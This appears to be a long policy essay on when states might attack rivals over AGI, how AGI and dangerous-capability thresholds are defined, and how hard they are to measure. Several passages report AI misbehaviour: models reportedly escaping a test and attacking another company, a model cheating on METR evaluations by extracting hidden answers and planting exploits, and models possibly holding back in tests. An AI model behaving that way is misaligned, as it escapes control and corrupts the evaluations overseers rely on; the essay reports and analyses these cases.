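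The first variable is the expected shift in the balance of power. A state has most reason to attack when it expects a large shift that will leave it exposed to a hostile rival. Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last.

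The second factor is how well the different ways of preventing the shift would work. Stealing a model, corrupting a training run and bombing a data centre could each fail for different reasons. A government with a good chance of succeeding covertly has less need to consider an open attack, and one with no workable option may focus on catching up instead.

The third variable is how bad the consequences of each option would be for the attacker. A hacking operation that the victim never traces does the attacker little harm. An air raid on another country's territory could bring sanctions and military retaliation, and between the United States and China the consequences could be as extreme as nuclear war.

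The last variable is how inevitable conflict with the rival seems to leaders. A government that expects to fight eventually would prefer to do so while it is still strong. One that trusts its rival can let that rival grow stronger, as Britain largely did with the United States around 1900. The same advance in AI could therefore alarm a country's enemies while hardly worrying its allies.

Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low. They judge that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Fearon's condition may explain why, even though the state with the monopoly has less to fear.

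Suppose Bloc A already has AGI and a 95% chance of winning a war, and Bloc B is about to catch up and restore even odds. Bloc A is now the declining state. With the same δ and c, the left side of the condition is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.40, compared with 0.355 for the earlier leap. Bloc A can expect 6.5 years' worth of the good from attacking and at most 2.8 from waiting, a much wider gap than Bloc B's 2 versus 1. Bloc A would also have seen what AGI can do, and could use it to plan the attack. A nuclear deterrent on Bloc B's side could still make the attack a terrible idea.

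*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* is gloomier. It uses Fearon's theory to argue that there is a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems. The two judgements may be closer than they look, because a 2% chance of war is low in absolute terms but most people would still call it significant if the war could be nuclear.

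Import AI describes a trap for people who advise governments. Teaching policymakers how much powerful AI could change the world may give them the beliefs that make an attack more likely, yet most people would think it crazy to keep policymakers uninformed. Advisers could partly avoid this trap by telling leaders how uncertain the path from AI research to military dominance is, because the belief is dangerous when leaders hold it confidently.

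### What game models add

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, in which each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The two countries get the most economic growth if both cooperate, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, since neither can then do better by changing only its own choice.

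In a hypothetical example, each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. A country does better by sabotaging whether the other cooperates (4 instead of 3) or sabotages (2 instead of 1), so both sabotage and get 2 each.

Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and destabilising "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs. Each addition makes the competition sharper and less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish a cheat in the next round. Fearon gives one reason it might not help, with the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. A dead gunslinger can't retaliate in the next round, and a country hit by a wonder weapon might not be able to either.

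An incentive to strike pre-emptively can also prevent a peaceful settlement. In Fearon's one-period model, no peaceful division is stable if the advantage of striking first is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war. If a bloc wins 80% of the time when it strikes first and 30% of the time when it strikes second, the advantage is 50 percentage points, so peace requires combined costs of at least half the value of the disputed good. Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains actual wars. European leaders in 1914 thought attacking first gave a large advantage, but they had lived with the same weapons for years without fighting.

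Finally, Root includes risks that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. These could create conditions for cooperation. In the made-up game, suppose each country loses 2 unless both cooperate. Sabotaging a cooperator now earns 2, less than the 3 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual sabotage is still an equilibrium too, because a country that cooperated alone would get −1 instead of 0, so the shared danger helps only if each country expects the other to respond to it by cooperating.

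Mutual sabotage could occur even if war is as unlikely as Burdette and Demelash estimate, since sabotage can be much cheaper and easier to deny than war. But the results depend on the payoffs, and nobody has measured how leaders in Washington or Beijing would value these outcomes.

### Four decisions over nuclear weapons

Governments have had to decide whether to attack or wait in response to nuclear threats. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. The United States considered attacking Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 and China's nuclear programme before 1964, but attacked neither. Four famous cases aren't enough to estimate how often states attack. Neither of the countries bombed had nuclear weapons, unlike the leading AI powers.

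The threshold for China was its first nuclear test. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy's envoy in Moscow sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against China's nuclear programme, and Khrushchev showed no interest. State Department planners later argued that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the military balance, that an attack would probably only delay the programme, and that the United States might not know where all the important facilities were. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let the test happen than launch an unprovoked attack. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

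The United States had fairly clear signs that China was approaching this threshold. American satellites had photographed the test site, and the Secretary of State announced in late September that a test might be near. Analysts still expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium. Most importantly, the planners judged that the threshold mattered less than people feared. In the model's terms, they expected p₂ to be only slightly higher than p₁, which removed most of the reason to attack.

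Kennedy stated his threshold publicly in September 1962, when he warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. The warning came too late to deter Khrushchev, who had already begun the deployment. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites, so Kennedy had much better evidence that the Soviets had crossed his threshold than a government is likely to have about an AI system.

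Kennedy knew less about the consequences of an attack. The air force couldn't promise to destroy every missile, and American intelligence badly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba. It also didn't know that they had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Khrushchev removed the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Rendall and colleagues cite the crisis as evidence that a government will risk nuclear war over a shift in power, but Kennedy also looked for an alternative to attacking after the Soviet Union had crossed a clear line.

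Israel's threshold in 1981 was the start-up of Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. The Israeli government said the reactor would begin operating between July and September, and that bombing it afterwards could spread radioactive material over the city. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June. The reactor's existence was public knowledge, and international inspectors had visited it, but whether Iraq meant to use it for a bomb was disputed.

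An attack on Iraq's reactor would have had far worse consequences after start-up, so start-up set a deadline for attacking even though Iraq was probably still years from a bomb. An AI project could have a similar deadline when training ends. Until then, an attacker might destroy the only copy of the unfinished model, but afterwards the owner could keep copies in many places. A rival might therefore attack well before the system had the ability that the rival feared.

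Iraq was at war with Iran and could do little to retaliate. After the raid it put more effort into a secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors uncovered the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the bombing delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to get one.

Before the strikes on Iran in June 2025, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and American officials were looking at two different thresholds. One was Iran's stock of enriched uranium, which inspectors could measure. The International Atomic Energy Agency had reported that Iran held about 400 kilograms enriched to 60%, not far below the roughly 90% typical of weapons. The other was a decision to build a bomb, which inspectors could not see. Netanyahu said that Iran had enough uranium for nine bombs, had begun steps to turn it into weapons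 and might have a bomb within months. In March, the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years. The attacks heavily damaged large, well-known buildings, but the attackers were not sure what had happened to a few hundred kilograms of enriched uranium, and inspectors could no longer verify where it was. A country that attacked an AI laboratory would have a similar problem, because it would have to look for any copies of the model's files.

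## Choosing what the threshold measures

People who set thresholds for AI can count the computing power used to train a model, but that is only loosely related to what the model can do. They can instead ask whether the model matches a capable person, which is closer to what a rival fears but much harder to test. Iran's nuclear program posed a similar problem, because inspectors could measure enriched uranium but not how close the country's leaders were to ordering a bomb.

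### Comparing AI with people

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI itself would judge whether these conditions were met, so it could avoid the obligation by deciding that its rival was careless. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but includes neither the definition nor the promise to help.

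OpenAI's definition of AGI leaves open how to count work. Suppose desk work makes up 60% of the value of all work, and an AI system outperforms people at 80% of it. The system is then better at 48% of all work, just short of "most". If OpenAI leaves out manual work, the same system is better at 80% of the work counted and easily passes. These shares also change with prices. Once AI does a job cheaply, that job makes up less of the economy, and the work that people still do better makes up more.

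People already disagree about whether existing models qualify. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition, or came close enough. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits on the future of AI, because the model couldn't yet do things like run a vending machine at a profit. Both were judging the same public model, so their dispute was at least partly about what the definition meant, and two rival governments would have the same dispute with less information.

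In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single AGI milestone with a scale. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the levels: a "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. General systems of about 2024 were at "Emerging", below all of these. AlphaGo rates as "Virtuoso", but only as a narrow system. The scale rates what a system can do, not how it does it, and doesn't require anyone to act when a system moves up a level.

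*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the scale for treating every system as either narrow or general, and propose five degrees of generality instead. An agent that is excellent at every science but very poor at law, music and cooking has no obvious place on the original scale, although it might worry a rival most. The percentiles are also hard to calculate. A "skilled adult" in chemistry could be a professional chemist or someone who once passed an exam, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the scale, concludes that existing tests lack robust comparisons with people.

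*Four Phases of AGI* treats human-level AGI as one of four blurry bands, between below-human and moderately superhuman systems. The human-level band might be so narrow that by the time two governments agreed a system was in it, the system's successor might already be past human level.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the human comparison measurable. It defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which describes rivals sabotaging each other's bids for dominance, but *A Definition of AGI* does not link its threshold to such a response.

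Hendrycks and colleagues take their method from psychology. Researchers spent more than a century looking for patterns in people's results on mental tests, and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory groups the abilities they found into broad domains. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten of these domains, each worth 10 points, and define AGI as a score of 100%. Anyone can test an AI system by hand, giving it tasks adapted from human tests and adding up the points for the abilities it has.

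| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

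Both models score zero on storing new long-term memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. Because the ten domains are weighted equally, a 90% mark for speed still adds 9 points to the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that this total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten marks and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero.

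*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the method with fixing its domains in advance, so that a developer can't pass by picking the ones its model is good at. But the definition leaves out autonomous agency and leaves unclear whether an ability counts if the model shows it only when prompted. Both gaps matter for human-level decision-making. Planning is one of five abilities within on-the-spot reasoning, so a system that couldn't plan at all would lose fewer than 10 points. A system that ran a laboratory well but relied on written notes for memory might never score above 90%.

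The score has a different purpose from the charter's definition. Hendrycks and his co-authors want it to measure the abilities of an educated individual, and they say it does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. A government worried about its rival's economy or army would need further evidence.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft made AGI a term in a contract worth billions of dollars. Their 2019 agreement became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it used almost the same definition as OpenAI's charter. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. This gave OpenAI a motive to declare AGI early and Microsoft a motive to dispute the declaration.

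A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a financial test. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, citing a report by The Information, says the systems also had to be capable of generating about $100 billion for early investors. Profits are easier to check than intelligence, but the two don't always go together. OpenAI could reach $100 billion by selling advertisements next to an ordinary chatbot. It could also build an outstanding research agent, keep it for internal use and earn nothing from it directly.

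Under new terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. The panel made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI falsely, but OpenAI could still delay verification by not declaring AGI.

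The agreement also covered the possibility that Microsoft would build AGI first. Any models it developed with OpenAI's technology to reach AGI, before AGI was declared, would be subject to thresholds set in compute, which can be measured. Microsoft described these thresholds as far larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

The two companies settled the matter in April 2026 by removing AGI from their agreement. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but loses exclusivity. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was no longer in force. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026)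 confirms this and quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position, who said the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty". Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported another revision in July, but the loss of exclusivity he describes was already part of the April terms.

Microsoft and OpenAI preferred fixed dates to a threshold that one of them might claim to have crossed, even though they could sue each other, appoint a panel and settle their differences with money. Bloc A and Bloc B would have none of those options.

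### Dangerous abilities

AI companies' safety policies set thresholds for particular harmful abilities rather than for general intelligence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds in each of three categories. "High" abilities significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Critical" abilities create a new kind of threat.

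| Category | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes all the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal |
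| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A High rating for cybersecurity or biology requires protection against theft and safeguards against misuse before release. A High rating for self-improvement requires only the protection against theft. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified them.

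OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a level. It first runs automated tests, with scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached the level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results alongside other evidence and can order further tests. The company's leaders accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because a model might do worse in a test than it could in real use if the testers used it badly or it held back.

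The wording still leaves room for disagreement. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked another company using a previously unknown flaw. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. Another person in the article thought the model might have to carry out a more severe attack, such as taking control of the core of a computer's operating system. The definition gives no numbers for "many" systems or "all severity levels", so neither reading is obviously wrong.

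Uncertainty can also be a reason for caution. In August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities in a newer model, Astra, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating in September. A threshold that applies unless a company can rule out an ability takes effect earlier than one that requires proof of it. It will also cause more false alarms, which do little harm when the response is better monitoring but could be disastrous if the response is an air strike.

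### Measuring faster AI research

The self-improvement levels come closest to what a rival fears, because they concern the step from human-level research to an intelligence explosion. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical level takes effect too late. Progress must run at five times the 2024 pace for "several months" before the line counts as crossed, and six months at that pace would produce two and a half years' worth of progress. The framework also doesn't define a generation of models or explain how to recognise a superhuman research scientist. Outside evaluators tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but not for self-improvement.

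Under the proposed remedy, OpenAI would stop when models can succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, which is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. An independent body would measure this. The threshold is clearer, but the evaluators would need many test tasks of that length, and each would be slow and expensive to make.

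Anthropic uses a lower multiple. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, covers AI that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where rapid progress might upset the balance of power. For AI research, the test is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress for a sustained period.

An evaluator first has to choose a normal pace of progress. Version 2 of the policy, from 2024, used the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown about 35-fold a year. Two years' growth in one year would therefore be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. A slower baseline would make the threshold easier to reach.

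The evaluator next compares the current pace with the baseline and checks that any speedup lasts. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on an index of ability. A jump of 5 points in one month might only reflect the release of a large model that took a year to prepare. Gains at a rate of 20 points a year over several releases would be much better evidence of a lasting speedup. The evaluator also has to separate the contribution of AI from that of extra chips or staff.

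The test concerns the pace of progress, which may rise much less than researchers' own productivity. Even a careful measurement can be inconclusive. For example, METR's estimate of 1.9-fold for Anthropic was too uncertain to confirm or rule out a twofold acceleration.

Anthropic judges its own models and publishes its reasoning in Risk Reports. The new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A similar exception lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

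The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets one capability level for accelerating AI research and another for automating it. A model reaches the first level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the second when it can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same total cost. A system that replaced a team at ten times the cost would fall short of the second level. But running costs tend to fall, so the same model might reach that level a year later with no new capabilities.

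The framework's cyber and weapons levels measure whether a model would help attackers enough to add severe harm. When a model reaches a level, the framework calls for stronger security against theft and, before release, a case that the remaining risk is acceptable. As at the other two companies, the developer makes these judgments. These policies may also change at short notice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), for example, promises to revise the Preparedness Framework. A rival government that planned around one version could end up watching for a level that no longer exists.

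### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act bases its threshold on the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can calculate before a model is finished. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). A common rule of thumb estimates the total by multiplying the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of pieces of text in its training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion values and 10 trillion pieces of text would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

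The developer counts the operations and has two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model meets the condition or it knows that the model will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't ban training above 10^25 operations, and it doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. A secret defence project in Bloc A could therefore be far above the threshold and have no obligations under the Act.

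A fixed computation threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same ability with less computation. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that the computation needed for a model's main phase of training halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% interval). At the fastest rate in that range, the requirement halves eight times in three years, so a model that once took 10^25 operations would take about 4 × 10^22. At the slowest rate, it would take about 1.7 × 10^24. In either case, a developer could build an equally capable model without crossing the threshold.

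A developer can also get more ability from a small training run by distilling a larger model, or by letting the finished model think for longer before it answers. The threshold does not count the computation used for this longer thinking, because it happens after training. Meanwhile, larger budgets push more models over 10^25, including some that are no longer near the frontier. The Commission can change the number, but that won't restore the link between computation and ability for long. The threshold is more useful for deciding which models to examine than as evidence that a rival has gained anything.

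### Self-sufficiency

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes watching for a different milestone, a completely self-sufficient AI population. To qualify, the AI systems and the machines that support them would have to be able to keep copying themselves indefinitely if everyone on Earth suddenly died. Robots would have to repair power stations, mine quartz for chips, build factories and replace themselves. The systems would eventually need to make new scientific discoveries as materials ran short.

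Cotra chose a self-sufficient AI population as her milestone because it connects directly to the danger that AI might kill everyone. An AI system that depended on people for electricity would destroy itself by killing them. The definition also depends on what people have built, since an AI that could run a power station is not self-sufficient while humans still run them all. She considers this an advantage because she expects companies to automate quickly once they can, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future. In early 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

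Nobody is responsible for judging whether this threshold has been crossed, and crossing it triggers nothing. Cotra expects an ambiguous period when a few people still work in the supply chain and nobody knows whether AI could replace them. An owner could exploit this by keeping some human staff as evidence that the threshold hasn't been crossed. But mines, power stations and robot factories are harder to hide than files, so a rival would be more likely to notice this threshold approaching than most other thresholds.

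Self-sufficiency would be a poor warning of dominance, though. Cotra accepts that AI systems might take control of the world while still relying on people for physical work, and she does not want anyone to delay safety measures until self-sufficiency is obvious. A state might likewise gain a decisive advantage from AI long before its robots could operate without people.

### One research agent and every definition

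Suppose a company in Bloc A has built an agent that directs AI research programmes for three months at a time without human managers, about as well as a typical professional. It outperforms the typical professional at 70% of desk work, which makes up 60% of the value of all work. It gets full marks in nine of the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI*, but it can't store new long-term memories and depends on notes.

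The agent can break into moderately protected networks by itself, but not well-defended ones. Because the company removed sensitive biology from the training data, the agent is no more help to a would-be bioterrorist than the tools of 2021. It has made the company's AI progress 1.6 times as fast and earned $3 billion in profit. Running it costs three times as much as employing the researchers it could replace. Training it took 6 × 10^24 operations.

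Bloc B warned earlier that it would disable any AI in Bloc A that directed research for three months without human managers. By that standard it has grounds to act, while Bloc A's company can truthfully report that it has no AGI under most definitions and no model at a Critical level. Small changes would alter which thresholds the agent crosses. If the company had used twice the computation to train the same agent, the EU's presumption would apply even though the agent was no more dangerous. If the company gave the agent a lasting memory, the score would rise from 90% to 100%, making the agent AGI by that definition.

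| Threshold | Crossed? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bloc B's warning | Yes | It directs research for three months without human managers |
| Human-level decision-making AI | Arguably | It decides as well as a capable person in AI research, but nobody has tried it elsewhere |
| OpenAI's charter, and the 2019 contract | No, unless only desk work counts | It is better at 42% of all work, or 70% of desk work |
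| $100 billion profit test | No | It has earned 3% of the amount |
| Current OpenAI–Microsoft terms | Not applicable | AGI no longer triggers anything |
| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" | Arguably | It beats the typical professional at most desk work but can't retain new skills |
| AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues | No | It scores 90% |
| OpenAI, High self-improvement | Yes | It does more than a good research assistant |
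| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | No | It is not superhuman, and progress is 1.6 times as fast, not five times |
| OpenAI, High cybersecurity | Yes | It attacks moderately protected networks by itself |
| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | No | It can't break into well-defended systems |
| OpenAI, High biology | No | It gives novices no extra help |
| Anthropic's twofold acceleration | No | Progress is 1.6 times as fast |
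| Google DeepMind, automated AI research | No | It costs three times as much as the researchers |
| EU AI Act's presumption | No | Training took 6 × 10^24 operations |
| Self-sufficient AI population | No, by a wide margin | People build, power and repair everything it runs on |

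## Telling whether a rival has crossed it

The company in Bloc A knows what its research agent costs to run and how long it can work without a manager, but Bloc B would have to find this out from abroad. Even people who can run a model as often as they like get very different answers about what it can do, and a foreign intelligence service would face the same difficulties with less access to the model.

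### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. An AI agent has to explore each game, work out its rules, infer the goal and plan its moves. A human-level decision-maker would need similar abilities in any new job.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it.

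In September 2026 ARC Prize published two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can see and remember. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its private reasoning between requests and used compaction, a way of summarising the earlier parts of a long session.

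OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and enabled compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so 100% is well above ordinary human performance.

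OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs support OpenAI's point about harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with 99.9%, and mentioned the harness in a footnote. Many people then compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, Standard. TNW admits it made this mistake too. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement.

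ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the work of running a company or a research programme.

Both scores are correct. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter better shows what Astra can do when its owner sets it up well. Bloc B should care more about the Provider Adapter score, since Bloc A would presumably use its best harness. But if Bloc B's spies stole a model's weights without the harness, their tests might give a result closer to the lower score, and they could badly underestimate the model.

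### How long a task an AI can finish

METR, the non-profit that examined Anthropic's internal data, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. A simple version of the curve is

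p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't show that an agent can replace an employee for half a day, because most of the tasks are self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with answers that a computer can check. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor, and someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

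In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same test runs. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what the secret tests contained.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding the runs with cheating raises the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the top of which is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success raises the estimate to over 270 hours.

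How testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards the four tasks it cheated on, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Sol's cheating affected several of the longest tasks, which most influence the estimate for a strong model.

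Counting cheating as failure is reasonable when testing whether Sol can do the work within the rules. But breaking into the test's hidden files is a skill that would interest a rival's cyber command, and Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if it hadn't found a shortcut.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared. From these it concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

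Besides the problem of cheating, METR's measurements become less reliable as models approach the levels that would most alarm a rival. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't, to find the level in between. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR's interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours.

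### Tests of judgement and real work

On 20 November, METR published newer results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title goes on to say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgement.

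In one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results matter more for human-level decision-making than another doubling of the time horizon would, because a research director has to choose a direction before anyone knows whether it will work.

Newsroom America puts the doubling time in METR's earlier plot at four months. At that rate, the 24-fold gap between the lowest and highest estimates for Sol equals about a year and a half of progress. A government could not use a measurement this uncertain to decide whether a rival was six months ahead.

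Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists what METR itself says its original tasks mostly leave out. The tasks don't involve other agents who might compete or cooperate. Few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few punish mistakes severely. Automatic scoring also leaves less room for value judgements. Witkin therefore thinks the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, because finishing a twelve-hour programming task is useful in itself. But the missing features are close to a description of what senior decision-makers deal with.

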